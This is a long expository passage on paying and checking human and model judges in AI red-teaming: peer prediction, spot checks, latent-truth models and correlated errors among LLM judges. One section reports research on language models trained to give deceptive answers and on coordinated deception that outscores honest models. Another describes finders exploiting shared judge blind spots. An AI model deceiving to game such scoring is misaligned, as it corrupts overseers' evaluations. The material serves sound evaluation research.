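An organiser who knows which model the judges use can run it on every transcript and calculate chance agreement separately for the transcripts it flags and those it doesn't. Judges who copy the model then earn nothing, because its answer accounts for all their agreement. But in this example the honest judges' reward also falls, from 0.15 to about 0.06, because the model can also detect much of what they notice. The organiser would have to more than double the price per point to keep them reading the transcripts. The method also fails if the judges switch to a model the organiser hasn't tried.

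### Comparing the answers of language models

Other researchers have applied peer prediction to language models themselves. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use it to evaluate and train models when no reliable judge is available. Several models answer the same question. A separate and often much smaller model, called the expert, then estimates how likely one model's answer is, first without and then with another model's answer as a reference. The model that supplied the reference scores

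ln P(other answer | its answer) − ln P(other answer)

The reference's author scores 1.39 if the reference raises the expert's estimate from 10% to 40%, and −0.69 if it lowers the estimate to 5%. An honest, informative answer should help the expert predict what other models will say, while a false one should mislead it. Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is the highest-scoring equilibrium if all the models share the same prior beliefs. They also prove that if the models' beliefs differ, honesty is approximately an equilibrium when there are enough participants and experts.

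They tested the method on 37,079 questions in subjects from mathematics to law. They also trained an 8-billion-parameter model on deceptive answers, then used peer-prediction scores to choose better and worse answers for further training. This restored most of the accuracy lost in the deceptive training, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. It worked better than asking a 7-billion-parameter model to judge the answers directly.

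Small experts often did better than large ones at detecting deception. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert can't solve the question alone, so it relies more on the reference, which increases the gap between a helpful answer and a misleading one. Models that judged answers directly did worse than random guessing when they faced deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size difference was more than a hundredfold.

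The scores were much better for comparing models across a subject than for judging single answers. With the best expert, the correlation between an answer's score and its correctness was only 0.19, and with the largest expert it was negative. The correlation between average score and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Whether a reply is harmful often depends on context and interpretation, so the result for mathematics may be a poor guide to judging violations.

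Coordinated deception also remains a problem, because the proofs cover only a model that deceives alone. In one test with four participants, the deceptive models scored lower than the honest ones when they were in the minority, but higher when they made up at least half the group. With a much smaller expert, the honest models usually still scored higher, though results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive.

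## Random checks with penalties: lessons from peer grading

Peer prediction fails when judges all take the same shortcut, because the organiser can only measure whether they agree. If a trusted expert can check some of the work, the organiser can instead compare a sample of the verdicts with the expert's. University teachers have tried this with students who grade each other's essays. Grading essays resembles judging transcripts, since careful reading takes effort and experts have time for only a few.

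### A class that graded itself

In *Mechanical TA*, Wright, Thornton and Leyton-Brown (2015) describe three years of peer grading in a computer science course at the University of British Columbia. About 70 students wrote 14 short essays each, more than the teaching assistants could have marked. From the second year, three classmates graded each weekly essay without knowing whose it was, and the essay received the median of their marks.

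Every student began under supervision, with an assistant regrading each essay she reviewed and marking her reviews. Once her reviews were good enough, she became independent and received full marks for every review unless an assistant checked it. The software chose essays to check at random and added every essay with a grade of 80% or more, because a lazy grader could otherwise give everyone a high mark. An assistant who found a poor review could go back and mark the same student's earlier reviews, so she could lose marks she already had after one failed check. Students could also appeal against their own grades if they explained why in 100 words.

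In the first year, the standard for independence was low, so many unreliable graders met it and later went back to supervision after checks and appeals. In the third year, the course added a more detailed marking guide and practice essays whose marks four assistants had agreed on. Every student was independent by the end of that term. Independent students wrote better reviews than supervised ones. This doesn't prove that the checks kept them careful, since they had to write good reviews to become independent, and there was no class without checks to compare them with.

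A rebuilt version of the software ran in four later, larger courses. *Mechanical TA 2* (Zarkoob and Leyton-Brown, 2024) reports that assistants checked between 474 and 934 essays per course. With 11 assignments and at most 194 students, that was at least a fifth of all the essays. Zarkoob and Leyton-Brown acknowledge that checking enough essays to give students strong incentives can be very expensive, so the assistants concentrated on essays with suspiciously high grades, large disagreements between graders, or graders who were still under supervision.

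### Why comparing judges can't rule out shortcuts

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) examined whether peer prediction could reduce the number of checks in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*. In their model, reading an essay carefully takes effort and gives a grader useful but imperfect evidence of its quality. Glancing at it takes no effort and reveals something that looks the same to every grader, such as its length, which may be unrelated to quality.

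Most peer-prediction formulas work for any group of three or more graders and don't require the organiser to know in advance how graders' observations are distributed. Gao and colleagues prove that no payment rule with these two properties can make careful, honest grading the best-paid equilibrium in every setting.

The proof relies on the organiser being able to base pay only on patterns of answers. Suppose a rule pays more for one pattern than another. In a setting where glancing produces the better-paid pattern and reading produces the other, everyone earns more by glancing. If the two patterns pay the same, everyone is still better off glancing, because reading takes effort. Every rule therefore rewards the shortcut in at least one setting. The proof doesn't establish how common such settings are, but the judges in the previous section who searched for a word instead of reading were in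 one.

Gao and colleagues then compare two ways of using trusted checks. In both, an assistant grades a random share of the essays, and the organiser pays the graders of those essays according to how closely their grades match the assistant's. For the remaining essays, the hybrid scheme pays graders by peer prediction and the simpler scheme pays them a flat amount.

Gao and colleagues prove that the hybrid needs at least as many checks as the simpler scheme, even though it draws on more information. Their proof covers every peer-prediction formula of this kind that they knew of. If everyone else is glancing, a student who starts to read will disagree with them and lose peer-prediction pay, so the checks have to make up for that loss as well as for her effort. Under the simpler scheme's flat pay, she loses nothing by disagreeing. The simpler scheme also gives a stronger guarantee, because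 it makes careful grading a dominant strategy, while the hybrid only makes it the best-paid equilibrium.

### How often to check a judge

Let c be the cost of reading an item, p the share of items the organiser checks and W the flat payment for an unchecked item. If the organiser checks the item, a judge who has read it earns Y₁ on average, and one who has used the best available shortcut earns Y₂. Reading pays better when

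(1 − p) × W + p × Y₁ − c > (1 − p) × W + p × Y₂

The flat payment is the same on both sides, which leaves

p > c / (Y₁ − Y₂)

The minimum check rate is the cost of effort divided by how much real effort raises the reward for a checked item.

Of the transcripts in the previous section, 30% contain violations. Careful judges are right 80% of the time, and reading costs them $1. For checked items, Gao and colleagues use a version of Dasgupta and Ghosh's formula that gives the judge points for agreeing with the expert more often than chance predicts. If the expert is always right and a point is worth $40, a careful judge earns an average of $10.08 per checked transcript.

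| Shortcut | Average reward when checked | Gain from reading | Minimum check rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always giving the same answer | $0 | $10.08 | 10% |
| Searching for a word unrelated to harm | $0 | $10.08 | 10% |
| Searching for a word that gives the right answer 70% of the time | $6.72 | $3.36 | 30% |
| Searching for a word that gives the right answer 75% of the time | $8.40 | $1.68 | 60% |
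| Copying a language model that is right 90% of the time | $13.44 | None | No rate is high enough |

Judges now earn nothing by searching for the unrelated word, however many of them do it. Good shortcuts are harder to deal with, because reading improves little on them. In the last row, checks can't make reading pay better than using the model, because the model agrees with the expert more often than a careful judge does.

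These results assume that the organiser wants as few checks as possible and doesn't care how much it pays in total. That makes sense when the reward is a course mark or a badge, but an organiser paying cash has to weigh the cost of checks against the cost of rewards. If it raises the value of a point to $80, it can halve every check rate in the table. Gao and colleagues also assume that graders care only about their average reward and treat all essays the same way.

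### The reply from peer-prediction researchers

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Spot Check Equivalence*, dispute the conclusion that peer prediction makes things worse. They propose comparing payment schemes by the share of items an organiser would have to check at random to get the same effort for the same total pay. A scheme no better than paying people at random scores 0, and one that works as well as checking every item scores 1.

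In one simulation, several peer-prediction formulas were tested on 50 workers, who each labelled 50 items and earned money according to their rank. The workers' error rates came from a real Mechanical Turk job. When workers made a moderate effort, the correlated agreement mechanism was equivalent to checking slightly less than half of the items, and simply paying for matching answers was equivalent to checking more than 60%. All the formulas did worse when workers made little effort, because each worker's answers were then compared with noisy ones.

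The good result from paying for matching answers is surprising, because such payments can lead judges to skip the reading and use a shortcut they share. The simulation excluded that possibility by assuming that workers always reported what they had observed, and that those who made no effort gave independent random answers.

Xu and colleagues make three objections to the 2016 result. Gao and colleagues fixed the reward for a checked item, although an organiser can reduce the number of checks as far as it likes by raising that reward. They also left out tournaments, which pay by rank and usually get more effort for the money. Finally, they assumed that graders who make no effort agree perfectly, and the failure of peer prediction follows from that assumption.

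But Xu and colleagues concede that the last assumption could still support a very strong criticism of peer prediction, because shared signals that take little effort to observe are common. Someone rating a chatbot's replies, for example, can tell whether a reply sounds authoritative much more easily than whether it is true. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether judges share a shortcut, and people who judge chatbot transcripts probably do. Other researchers have tried to design formulas that resist such signals, for instance by paying careful judges to predict what careless ones will answer.

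### Checks that depend on the report

The schemes so far check every report at the same rate. Zarkoob, Fu and Leyton-Brown (2019), in *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems*, found that an organiser can save work by varying the rate with the grade. In their model, an essay is either good or bad. A student earns R if an assistant checks her report and agrees with it, and nothing otherwise. When good grades are more common, the rates that require the least work are

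rate for "good" = (c / R) / (P(bad | bad) − P(bad))

rate for "bad" = (c / R) / (P(good | good) − P(good))

Here P(bad) is the chance that a careful grader considers an essay bad, and P(bad | bad) is the same chance given that another careful grader considered it bad.

In one of their examples, 80% of essays are good, careful graders are right 90% of the time, and the reward is worth 25 times the effort of reading an essay. The formulas then give check rates of about 10% for a report of "good" and 29% for a report of "bad". With three students grading each essay, an assistant has to read 18% of the essays, compared with 50% if the rate is the same for every report. The saving shrinks with more graders, because it becomes more likely that at least one will report "bad". With ten graders, the assistant has to read 23%.

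The best scheme also wastes some of the assistant's work. If one student's report leads to a check, the organiser sometimes ignores the result when setting the reward for a classmate who graded the same essay. Zarkoob and colleagues prove that using every result for every student would require more checks overall.

An organiser can't copy these checking rates without also copying the payment rule. Under that rule, students can earn something only when they are checked, so checking "bad" answers more often makes "bad" more attractive and offsets the temptation to write "good" without reading. In the University of British Columbia course, independent students got full marks unless somebody checked their grading, and the automatic checks on high grades discouraged them from giving high grades. If an organiser pays judges automatically and penalises them for failed checks, checking "violation"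 verdicts three times as often would discourage them from reporting violations.

### What a finder risks

Random checks can also deter finders from fabricating reports, but the organiser has to make a failed check cost more than the lost bonus. Suppose that it pays a bonus B for every report but applies a trusted check to a random share p of them. The check upholds a given report with probability q. If it doesn't, the finder loses the bonus and pays a penalty F. On average, a submission earns

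(1 − p) × B + p × (q × B − (1 − q) × F)

which simplifies to

B − p × (1 − q) × (B + F)

With a bonus of $50, a penalty of $450 and a fraction p of reports checked, a fabricated report that always fails a check earns $50 − $500p on average, so it loses money if the organiser checks more than 10% of reports. A finding with an even chance of being upheld earns $50 − $250p on average and loses money only if the organiser checks more than 20%. The table does not include the finder's time.

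| Chance of being upheld | 10% of reports checked | 20% checked | 40% checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | −$50 | −$150 |
| 50% | $25 | $0 | −$50 |
| 90% | $45 | $40 | $30 |

The organiser can therefore set the check rate according to whether it wants to receive borderline outputs. A rate of 15% would make fabrication unprofitable but still give finders a reason to submit borderline outputs, some of which may be worth knowing about. Above 20%, finders would not submit them.

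Careful finders can be penalized too. Someone who is 90% sure of each report and has a 20% chance of being checked has a 2% chance of a penalty each time. Over 20 reports she earns $800 on average, but she has a 33% chance of losing $450 at least once. Some people can't afford that risk, and mistakes in the trusted check would increase it.

Penalties are also hard to collect, because crowdsourcing sites generally let organisers pay workers but not fine them. If a worker can lose only the bonus, a fabricated report that costs $3 to write is worth sending unless the organiser checks more than 94% of reports. The organiser could demand deposits, as some have proposed for bug reports. It could also ban anyone who fails a check, but at a 10% check rate a fabricator collects nine bonuses on average, or $450, before she is caught, and she may be able to return under another name. If the organiser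 holds back payment and cancels those nine bonuses too, she gains nothing on average. Cancelling earlier bonuses is similar to the assistants' power to re-mark a student's earlier reviews.

### Double or nothing

Cancelling earlier earnings also lets an organiser penalise careless judges without taking money from them. In *Double or Nothing*, Shah and Zhou (2014) designed such a rule for workers who label data. The organiser hides a few test questions with known answers at random among the others. Workers can answer each question or choose "I'm not sure".

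In one example with three test questions, the payment starts at 10 cents. It doubles with each correct answer to a test question, up to 80 cents, stays the same when the worker skips one, and drops to zero if any answer is wrong. More generally, the organiser chooses a confidence level T below which workers should skip a question. With n test questions, the payment starts at the maximum multiplied by T^n, and each correct answer multiplies it by 1/T.

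A worker who is 60% sure of an answer expects it to multiply her payment by 0.6/T. If T is 50%, that is 1.2, so she should answer. If T is 75%, it is 0.8, so she should skip. Because she doesn't know which questions are tests, she should reason this way about all of them.

Shah and Zhou prove that double or nothing is the only rule that rewards skipping in the right places and also meets a mild condition: a worker gets the minimum payment if every test question she answers is wrong. Any rule that does both must pay the minimum after even one wrong answer. A rule that pays 26.7 cents for each correct answer and 13.3 cents for each skip also encourages workers to skip when they are less than 50% sure. But under that rule, someone who guesses at random on yes-or-no questions earns 40 cents on average, compared with 10 cents under double or nothing.

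With only two possible answers, a worker is always at least 50% sure of the better one, so the 80-cent example gives her no reason to skip. An organiser who wants judges to skip doubtful transcripts needs a higher threshold. If T is 75%, the payment starts at about 34 cents and rises by a third with each correct answer. Random guessing still earns 10 cents on average, so a judge who doesn't know the answers earns much more by skipping. In red teaming, a skip also identifies a transcript that needs an expert.

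Shah and Zhou tried the rule on Mechanical Turk in nine tasks, including image labelling and speech transcription. They compared ordinary payment for each correct answer with double or nothing and with a version with several confidence levels. In each task, 35 workers used each scheme, for 945 completed assignments in total. Under the new schemes, workers made far fewer errors on the questions they chose to answer, and the total cost was similar or lower. In the multiple-choice tasks, majority votes were also usually more accurate under double or nothing, often with half as many errors or fewer.

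The experiment can't separate the effect of the payment formula from that of the skip button, because no group could skip questions under ordinary pay. Shah and Zhou call it preliminary and doubt that workers fully understood the rule in such a short time. They don't think moderate changes in the sums would have altered the results much. The rule is also harsh on honest workers. A judge who answers everything and is right 80% of the time has a 49% chance of getting at least one of three test questions wrong and earning nothing.

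### Spotting the test questions

Hidden test questions work only while workers can't recognise them. They are expensive to write, so organisers use a small number and show each one to many workers. *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* (Checco, Bates and Demartini, 2020) showed that workers who pool information about the questions they have seen can often identify the tests.

They simulated this with the records of two real labelling jobs. In the larger one, 230 workers made 76,183 judgements, and 4.3% of the questions were tests. Once the workers had shared enough information, they could have saved about half their time by attending only to the suspected tests. Their measured accuracy would have fallen by 4% and stayed above the level at which the organiser rejected workers. The simulation assumed that every worker took part. If only one in ten had taken part, they would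 have saved almost no time.

People took less advantage of knowing which questions were tests than the simulation assumed. In an experiment with 244 workers, Checco and colleagues marked the test questions for some of them. Those workers spent longer on the marked questions but didn't neglect the others, and their accuracy was 87.3%, compared with 79.4% for workers who saw no marks. However, they knew that the researchers had supplied the marks, so they may have behaved better than they would have if they had used their own tool to find the test questions.

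An organiser can make tests harder to recognise by using more of them and showing each to fewer people. It can also wait until the judges have submitted their verdicts and then choose which ordinary items to check, as the teaching assistants did with essays. Judges can't recognise these checks in advance, but an expert has to do new work for each one, whereas a test question can be reused.

Another approach is to make the tests visible to workers. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* studied this for tasks such as marking objects in images, where workers can put in more or less effort. Testing workers both at the start and at regular intervals kept quality higher than doing either alone, and adding warnings and bonuses improved it further.

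Checking more answers may also help less than one would expect from ordinary statistics. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025), a company checks n of a worker's answers and pays a bonus if her estimated quality passes a test. The error rate of such a test normally falls exponentially as n grows. But a worker who wants the bonus can adjust her effort to the test, and the relevant rate is then only 1/√(n log n). At that rate, going from 25 checked answers to 100 gives an improvement by a factor of about 2.4.

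The same work derives two requirements for a good test question. Its answer should be highly certain, and it should look like the ordinary questions. In experiments where people compared pairs of AI replies, test questions chosen this way revealed more about the workers' behaviour than the usual survey attention checks. It is hard to meet both requirements when the task is to judge harm. Transcripts that experts fully agree on tend to be obvious, and a judge can get those all right while guessing on the borderline cases that decide many finders' bonuses.

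## Estimating the truth from judges who disagree

Random checks depend on experts, who have little time. An organiser that collects several verdicts on each transcript can also learn from how its judges agree and disagree. Taking a majority vote discards that information and gives a careless judge's verdict the same weight as a careful one's. If two of three judges reject a finding, the finder earns nothing, even if the third judge is far more reliable. About 30% of panels were split in Anthropic's 2022 exercise, which suggests that such disagreements are common.

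Latent-truth models use only the judges' verdicts to estimate how reliable each judge is and which answers are correct. Dawid and Skene (1979) développed the best-known one in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* to estimate how often clinicians made errors in patients' records when nobody knew the patients' true condition.

### From verdicts to a probability

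*Data coding and diagnostic accuracy models*, a chapter in the guide to the statistical programming language Stan, describes the model in three parts. The first is the prior, which is the share of items in each true category. The second is an error table for each judge, which gives the chance of each verdict for each true category. The third is the assumption that judges make independent errors once the true category is fixed, so if one judge wrongly flags a harmless transcript, another judge is no more likely to do so.

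Suppose that 30% of transcripts contain a violation. Anna is right 90% of the time, and Ben and Carl are each right 60% of the time, whether or not there is a violation. Anna reports a violation in a transcript, and Ben and Carl report none. To find the probability that Anna is right, multiply the prior for each possibility by the chance of each judge's verdict:

violation: 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.0432

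no violation: 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.0252

After taking the verdicts into account, the probability of a violation (the posterior) is 0.0432 / (0.0432 + 0.0252), or about 63%. A majority vote would have rejected the finding.

In practice, the organiser doesn't know the prior or the judges' accuracy. Dawid and Skene estimate them with a loop:

1. Give each transcript a rough probability of containing a violation, such as the share of judges who reported one.
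2. Use these probabilities to fill in the prior and each judge's error table. A transcript with a probability of 63% counts as 0.63 of a violation and 0.37 of a harmless transcript, so Anna gets credit for 0.63 of a correct verdict.
3. Use the new prior and tables to recalculate every transcript's probability, as in the example.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Steps 2 and 3 together make up the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, which Dawid and Skene describe as "slow but sure". The data-labelling company Toloka, which publishes software for this method, calls step 2 the M-step and step 3 the E-step.

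The loop can work without an answer key because accurate judges agree with other people more often. If each judge is equally accurate on violations and harmless transcripts, two judges with accuracies a and b agree at a rate g, where

2g − 1 = (2a − 1) × (2b − 1)

Anna agrees with Ben 58% of the time and with Carl equally often, but Ben and Carl agree only 52% of the time. Each agreement rate gives one equation, and solving the three gives an accuracy of 90% for Anna and 60% for each of the others. With only two judges, there would be one equation and two unknown accuracies.

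The same agreement rates also fit accuracies of 10%, 40% and 40%, with every answer reversed. The organiser can rule this out by assuming that most judges are better than chance or by checking a few answers. *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation* (Paun, Carpenter and colleagues, 2018) used about five trusted answers per category to do this.

### Hard items and random answers

Dawid and Skene's model treats every item in a category as equally difficult. A later model, GLAD, estimates how hard each item is, so a judge loses less credibility for getting a difficult one wrong. Another, MACE, assumes that a judge either gives the correct answer or picks one out of habit, ignoring the item. It estimates how often each judge answers out of habit and which answers she then favours. Other extensions allow for judges whose errors are related. *Towards Good Practices for Efficiently Annotating Large-Scale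 Image Classification Datasets* (2021) lists several of these models and notes that none is best in every case.

Even the original model can handle a judge who always gives the same answer. If the judge reports "no violation" for every transcript, the chance of that verdict is 100% whether or not there is a violation, so it doesn't change the posterior probability of a violation.

### Comparisons with majority voting

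Paun and colleagues compared majority voting with several latent-truth models on four sets of human labels. The table shows the share of answers that matched trusted ones.

| Task | Items | Average labels per item | Majority vote | Dawid and Skene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 800 | 10 | 90% | 92% |
| Whether a phrase refers to something new in a text | 5,892 | 7 | 88% | 94% |
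| Which of two events came first | 462 | 10 | 94% | 94% |
| Which meaning a word has | 177 | 10 | 99% | 99% |

The largest gain was on labels from an online game, where a few excellent players did most of the labelling and many weaker ones did the rest. Majority voting was particularly poor at recognising the rarer categories. Averaged equally over the four categories, it recognised 63% of the items in each, compared with 87% for Dawid and Skene's model. This weakness matters for red teaming, where violations may be rare. On the word-meaning task, the annotators were all so accurate that there was little to correct.

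Li, Rubinstein and Cohn (2019), in *Truth Inference at Scale*, tested methods for combining workers' labels on ten real datasets and found that majority voting beat most of the existing models, including those with an error table for each worker. They argue that the models help when there are three or fewer labels per item or many unreliable workers, but that real datasets often have five or more labels from mostly good workers. Their own, simpler model was the only one that did significantly better than majority voting.

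*Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) describes two cases that help explain these mixed results. When a few experts work among many people who answer at random, Dawid and Skene's model identifies the experts, while a majority vote lets the random answers outweigh theirs. But when the experts know only one type of item, the model gives them too much weight on the other type and produces wrong answers. An organiser could have the same problem with a judge who knows chemistry well but has little idea what makes a reply about hacking dangerous. Estimating a separate table for each subject would help, but would leave less data for each one.

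### Tying pay to the estimate

A latent-truth model doesn't give anyone an incentive by itself. The organiser runs it after the judges have finished. If everyone gets flat pay, a judge who skims the transcripts earns more per hour than one who reads them. The model can give her verdicts less weight, but it can't recover information that no judge gathered.

The organiser could, however, use the posterior to pay finders. Suppose the bonus is $50, a submission takes $3 worth of the finder's time, and Anna, Ben and Carl judge everything. The table gives the average payment for a real violation and for a harmless output submitted as one.

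| Payment rule | Real violation | Harmless output |
|---|---|---|
| $50 if most judges report a violation | $39.60 | $10.40 |
| $50 multiplied by the posterior | $36.50 | $5.80 |
| $50 if the posterior is above 50% | $45.00 | $5.00 |
| $50 if the posterior is above 75% | $37.80 | $3.20 |
| $50 if the posterior is above 85% | $16.20 | $0.80 |

Paying in proportion to the posterior nearly halves the reward for a harmless output, but submitting one is still profitable. In this example, a 50% threshold is better for honest finders and slightly worse for fabricators, because it amounts to following Anna's judgment. Only the 85% threshold makes harmless outputs unprofitable, but it requires all three judges to report a violation, so two-thirds of real violations earn nothing.

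Paying by the posterior also makes one finder's income depend on what others submit. If fabricators submit enough fakes to lower the share of real violations from 30% to 5%, the posterior for the transcript that split the judges falls from 63% to 17%. A finder who submitted a real violation and got the same three verdicts would then earn $8.70 instead of $31.60.

Judges can earn money according to their estimated accuracy. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Inference Aided Reinforcement Learning for Incentive Mechanism Design in Crowdsourcing*, pay a worker for each item

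a × (s − 0.5) + b

where b is the base pay, a sets the size of the incentive, and s is the estimated probability that her answer was right. If a is $10, Anna earns about $1.30 more than the base pay for the transcript in the example, and Ben and Carl earn about $1.30 less.

Hu and colleagues prove that a judge does best by reading carefully and reporting honestly if everyone else does the same, there are enough items, and a is greater than the cost of reading divided by (her accuracy − 0.5). For a judge who is right 80% of the time and spends $1 worth of time on each transcript, a must be above $3.33. They also use a learning program to adjust a as workers respond. In simulations with workers who gradually changed their behaviour, the program gave the organiser about a third more value than the best fixed a, but they didn't test it on people.

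The proof assumes that someone who makes no effort is right half the time, which is unrealistic when violations are rare. If 10% of transcripts contain one, a judge who always answers "no violation" is right 90% of the time and would earn more than a careful judge who is right 80% of the time. Similarly, in Paun and colleagues' data, some of the game's players who admitted to spamming nearly always chose the most common label and were right about 74% of the time, while some established players were right only about 59% of the time.

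An organiser can avoid this by using the whole error table. It could pay judges for the share of violations they recognise minus the share of harmless transcripts they wrongly flag. The careful judge would score 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and anyone who always gave the same answer would score zero. But if only 1% of transcripts contain violations, each judge has to read hundreds of transcripts before the organiser can estimate well what share of violations they recognise.

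The estimates can also be far too high. Hu and colleagues replaced some of the labels in a real dataset with random ones and ran EM and another common method. Both overestimated the accuracy of the combined answers, by as much as 0.45 on a scale that effectively ran from 0.5 to 1. Hu and colleagues designed their own method to reduce this bias, because a payment scheme that relies on inflated estimates would keep rewarding poor work.

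### Who could game the estimate

Two colluding judges are enough to mislead the model in the example. Suppose Ben and Carl agree to submit identical verdicts, which are still right 60% of the time. They now always agree with each other, while Anna agrees with each of them 58% of the time. Under the model's assumption that judges make errors independently, Ben and Carl can agree perfectly only if neither ever makes a mistake. The estimated accuracy is therefore 100% for Ben and Carl and 58% for Anna, who is the best judge of the three. Ben and Carl would get the highest pay, and finders whose real violations only Anna recognised would get nothing.

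Hu and colleagues discuss the extreme case in which all the workers give the same answer to every item. With 100 items, their method estimates each worker's accuracy at 99%. They propose a warning signal that triggers when all the workers look nearly perfect and nearly all the items seem to belong to one category. The signal sets s to zero in the payment formula, which leaves every worker with less than the base pay. But they set the threshold at exactly the value that complete unanimity produces, so one colluder could avoid triggering the signal by changing a single answer. A looser threshold would catch more colluders but could also punish an honest panel that reviewed a batch with almost no violations.

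Saboteurs do less damage when they work alone. If a judge reverses all her answers, the model estimates that she is usually wrong and treats her "no" as evidence for "yes". *Confident in the Crowd* (2021) simulated a group of 40 ordinary workers, five experts and up to 40 saboteurs. Two probabilistic methods kept their accuracy until saboteurs made up about 35% of the group, though their results varied more from run to run as saboteurs were added. A weighted majority vote did worse than an unweighted one once saboteurs made up about 30% of the group.

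Planned attacks can succeed with far fewer people. *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems* (2021) tested attackers who chose answers to do the most damage to methods that estimate numbers instead of categories. Workers rated the sentiment of 700 documents from −100 to 100. When 10% of the workers were malicious, the average error of one method rose to almost 94 points. Two proposed defences reduced the errors substantially. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (Traganitis and Giannakis, 2021) uses the pattern of agreement between pairs of workers in Dawid and Skene's model to identify even large groups of adversaries who may be cooperating.

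A reliable judge who occasionally helps a friend is harder to detect. Suppose Anna approves a fabricated report from a finder she knows, and Ben and Carl reject it. Under majority voting, her friend earns nothing. If pay is proportional to the posterior, he earns $31.60, because the model gives her verdict so much weight. One lie among hundreds of honest verdicts hardly affects her estimated accuracy. Weighting judges by reliability therefore gives finders more reason to bribe the best ones. The organiser can make collusion harder by hiding finders' names and assigning transcripts at random. It can also send a transcript to an expert whenever a single judge's verdict decides the payment.

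### Language models that make the same mistakes

The independence assumption can fail even when nobody colludes. Suppose that three automated judges, each right 90% of the time, all report a violation, and the prior probability of a violation is 30%. If their errors are independent, the posterior is 99.7%. If they always make the same mistakes, three verdicts give no more information than one, and the posterior should be 79%.

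Studies find that language models make many of the same errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports that Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models in 2025 and found that on some benchmarks they agreed on wrong answers 60% of the time. Kohli tested nine models from seven developers on language inference questions, using the majority answer of 100 people as the truth. The number of independent judges that a panel is equivalent to can be estimated with the same adjustment that the section on DEF CON uses for repeated runs of one prompt, and Kohli does this with ρ as the average correlation between two judges' errors. On the main dataset, ρ was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors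 more similar.

When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Independent judges with the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02% of such questions. Dawid and Skene's method didn't solve the problem, as the accuracy figures show:

| Task | Majority of nine | Dawid and Skene | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language inference, varied texts | 72.0% | 70.7% | 71.8% |
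| Language inference, image captions | 77.7% | 77.6% | 84.2% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 88.7% | 89.5% | 91.2% |
| Choosing the better reply | 92.7% | 92.7% | 95.5% |

The best single model usually beat the whole panel, but an organiser needs trusted answers to identify that model. Kohli estimates that panels of ten people would be equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges on the inference and explanation tasks. This suggests that people's errors are also correlated, but less than the models' errors, unless the people all paste the transcripts into the same language model.

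More accurate models don't necessarily make more independent errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies. On a general test, each chose the better of two replies 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

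The results on safety questions are more worrying for red teaming. On 300 pairs of replies from a safety dataset, the three models were right 71% of the time on average, and the correlation was 0.60. They were worth about 1.4 independent judges, and their majority vote was right only 68% of the time. A panel of eleven models, including five small open ones, was worth about 3.1 judges and was right 71% of the time. Weaker judges can add information because they make different mistakes, but here they improved the vote by only a few points.

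*CARE* (2026) tries to correct for shared errors by modelling their causes, such as a common preference for long or well-styled replies. In tests with 11 to 20 small models as judges, its combined scores were more accurate than those of the methods it was compared with, including Dawid and Skene's. Kohli doubts that such corrections can do much when models from different companies share so many errors.

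Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted answers to measure the judges' accuracy and shared errors, and to choose a voting method. Their selection program chose plain majority voting for each of eight new datasets of factual questions. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues (2025) that if an automated judge is no more capable than the model it assesses, no correction for bias can reduce the number of trusted answers needed by more than half.

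Because judges can share errors, an organiser has to send experts some of the transcripts on which the judges agree, as well as those with a posterior near 50%. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) uses the uncertainty of Dawid and Skene's posterior to rank verdicts by risk, but warns that a posterior can be confident and wrong. If all the judges have the same blind spot, a finder who discovers it through repeated tries will produce false accepts with posteriors near 100%.

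### Disagreement about what counts as harm

All these methods assume that each item has one correct answer, as when a patient either has a disease or doesn't. But two people may read a reply carefully, understand it equally well and still disagree about whether it is harmful.

The DICES dataset was designed to study differences of opinion among raters. Large and diverse groups of raters gave over 2.5 million safety ratings to 1,340 chatbot conversations. *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024) explains that the dataset balances the raters' demographic backgrounds and treats their disagreements as diversity, not bias.

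Suppose that 70 of 100 judges see a phrase as a harmless joke, while the other 30 belong to a group that often hears it as a threat. If similar cases make up much of the data, Dawid and Skene's model would probably classify the phrase as harmless and estimate that the 30 judges raise many false alarms. More ratings would only push the posterior probability of "harmless" closer to 1. If pay depends on estimated accuracy, the 30 judges would lose money for answering sincerely and could earn more by reporting what they expect the majority to think. Google DeepMind avoided this problem in its 2024 exercise by keeping every rating.

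Not every disagreement reflects a difference in values. *DICES Dataset* (2023) acknowledges that researchers still need better ways to separate sincerely held beliefs from rater errors, badly designed tasks and poor-quality items. A judge who skims can disagree with the majority as often as one who sees a threat that others miss. An organiser who treats all disagreement as valuable has no reason to pay more for careful reading.

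An organiser can reply that it asks judges only whether an output breaks a written policy, not whether they personally consider it harmful. A rule against giving out a private person's home address, for example, leaves little room for differences in values. In such cases there is a correct answer, and latent-truth models are a reasonable way to estimate it. A written policy also helps finders, because they can read it before they start work.

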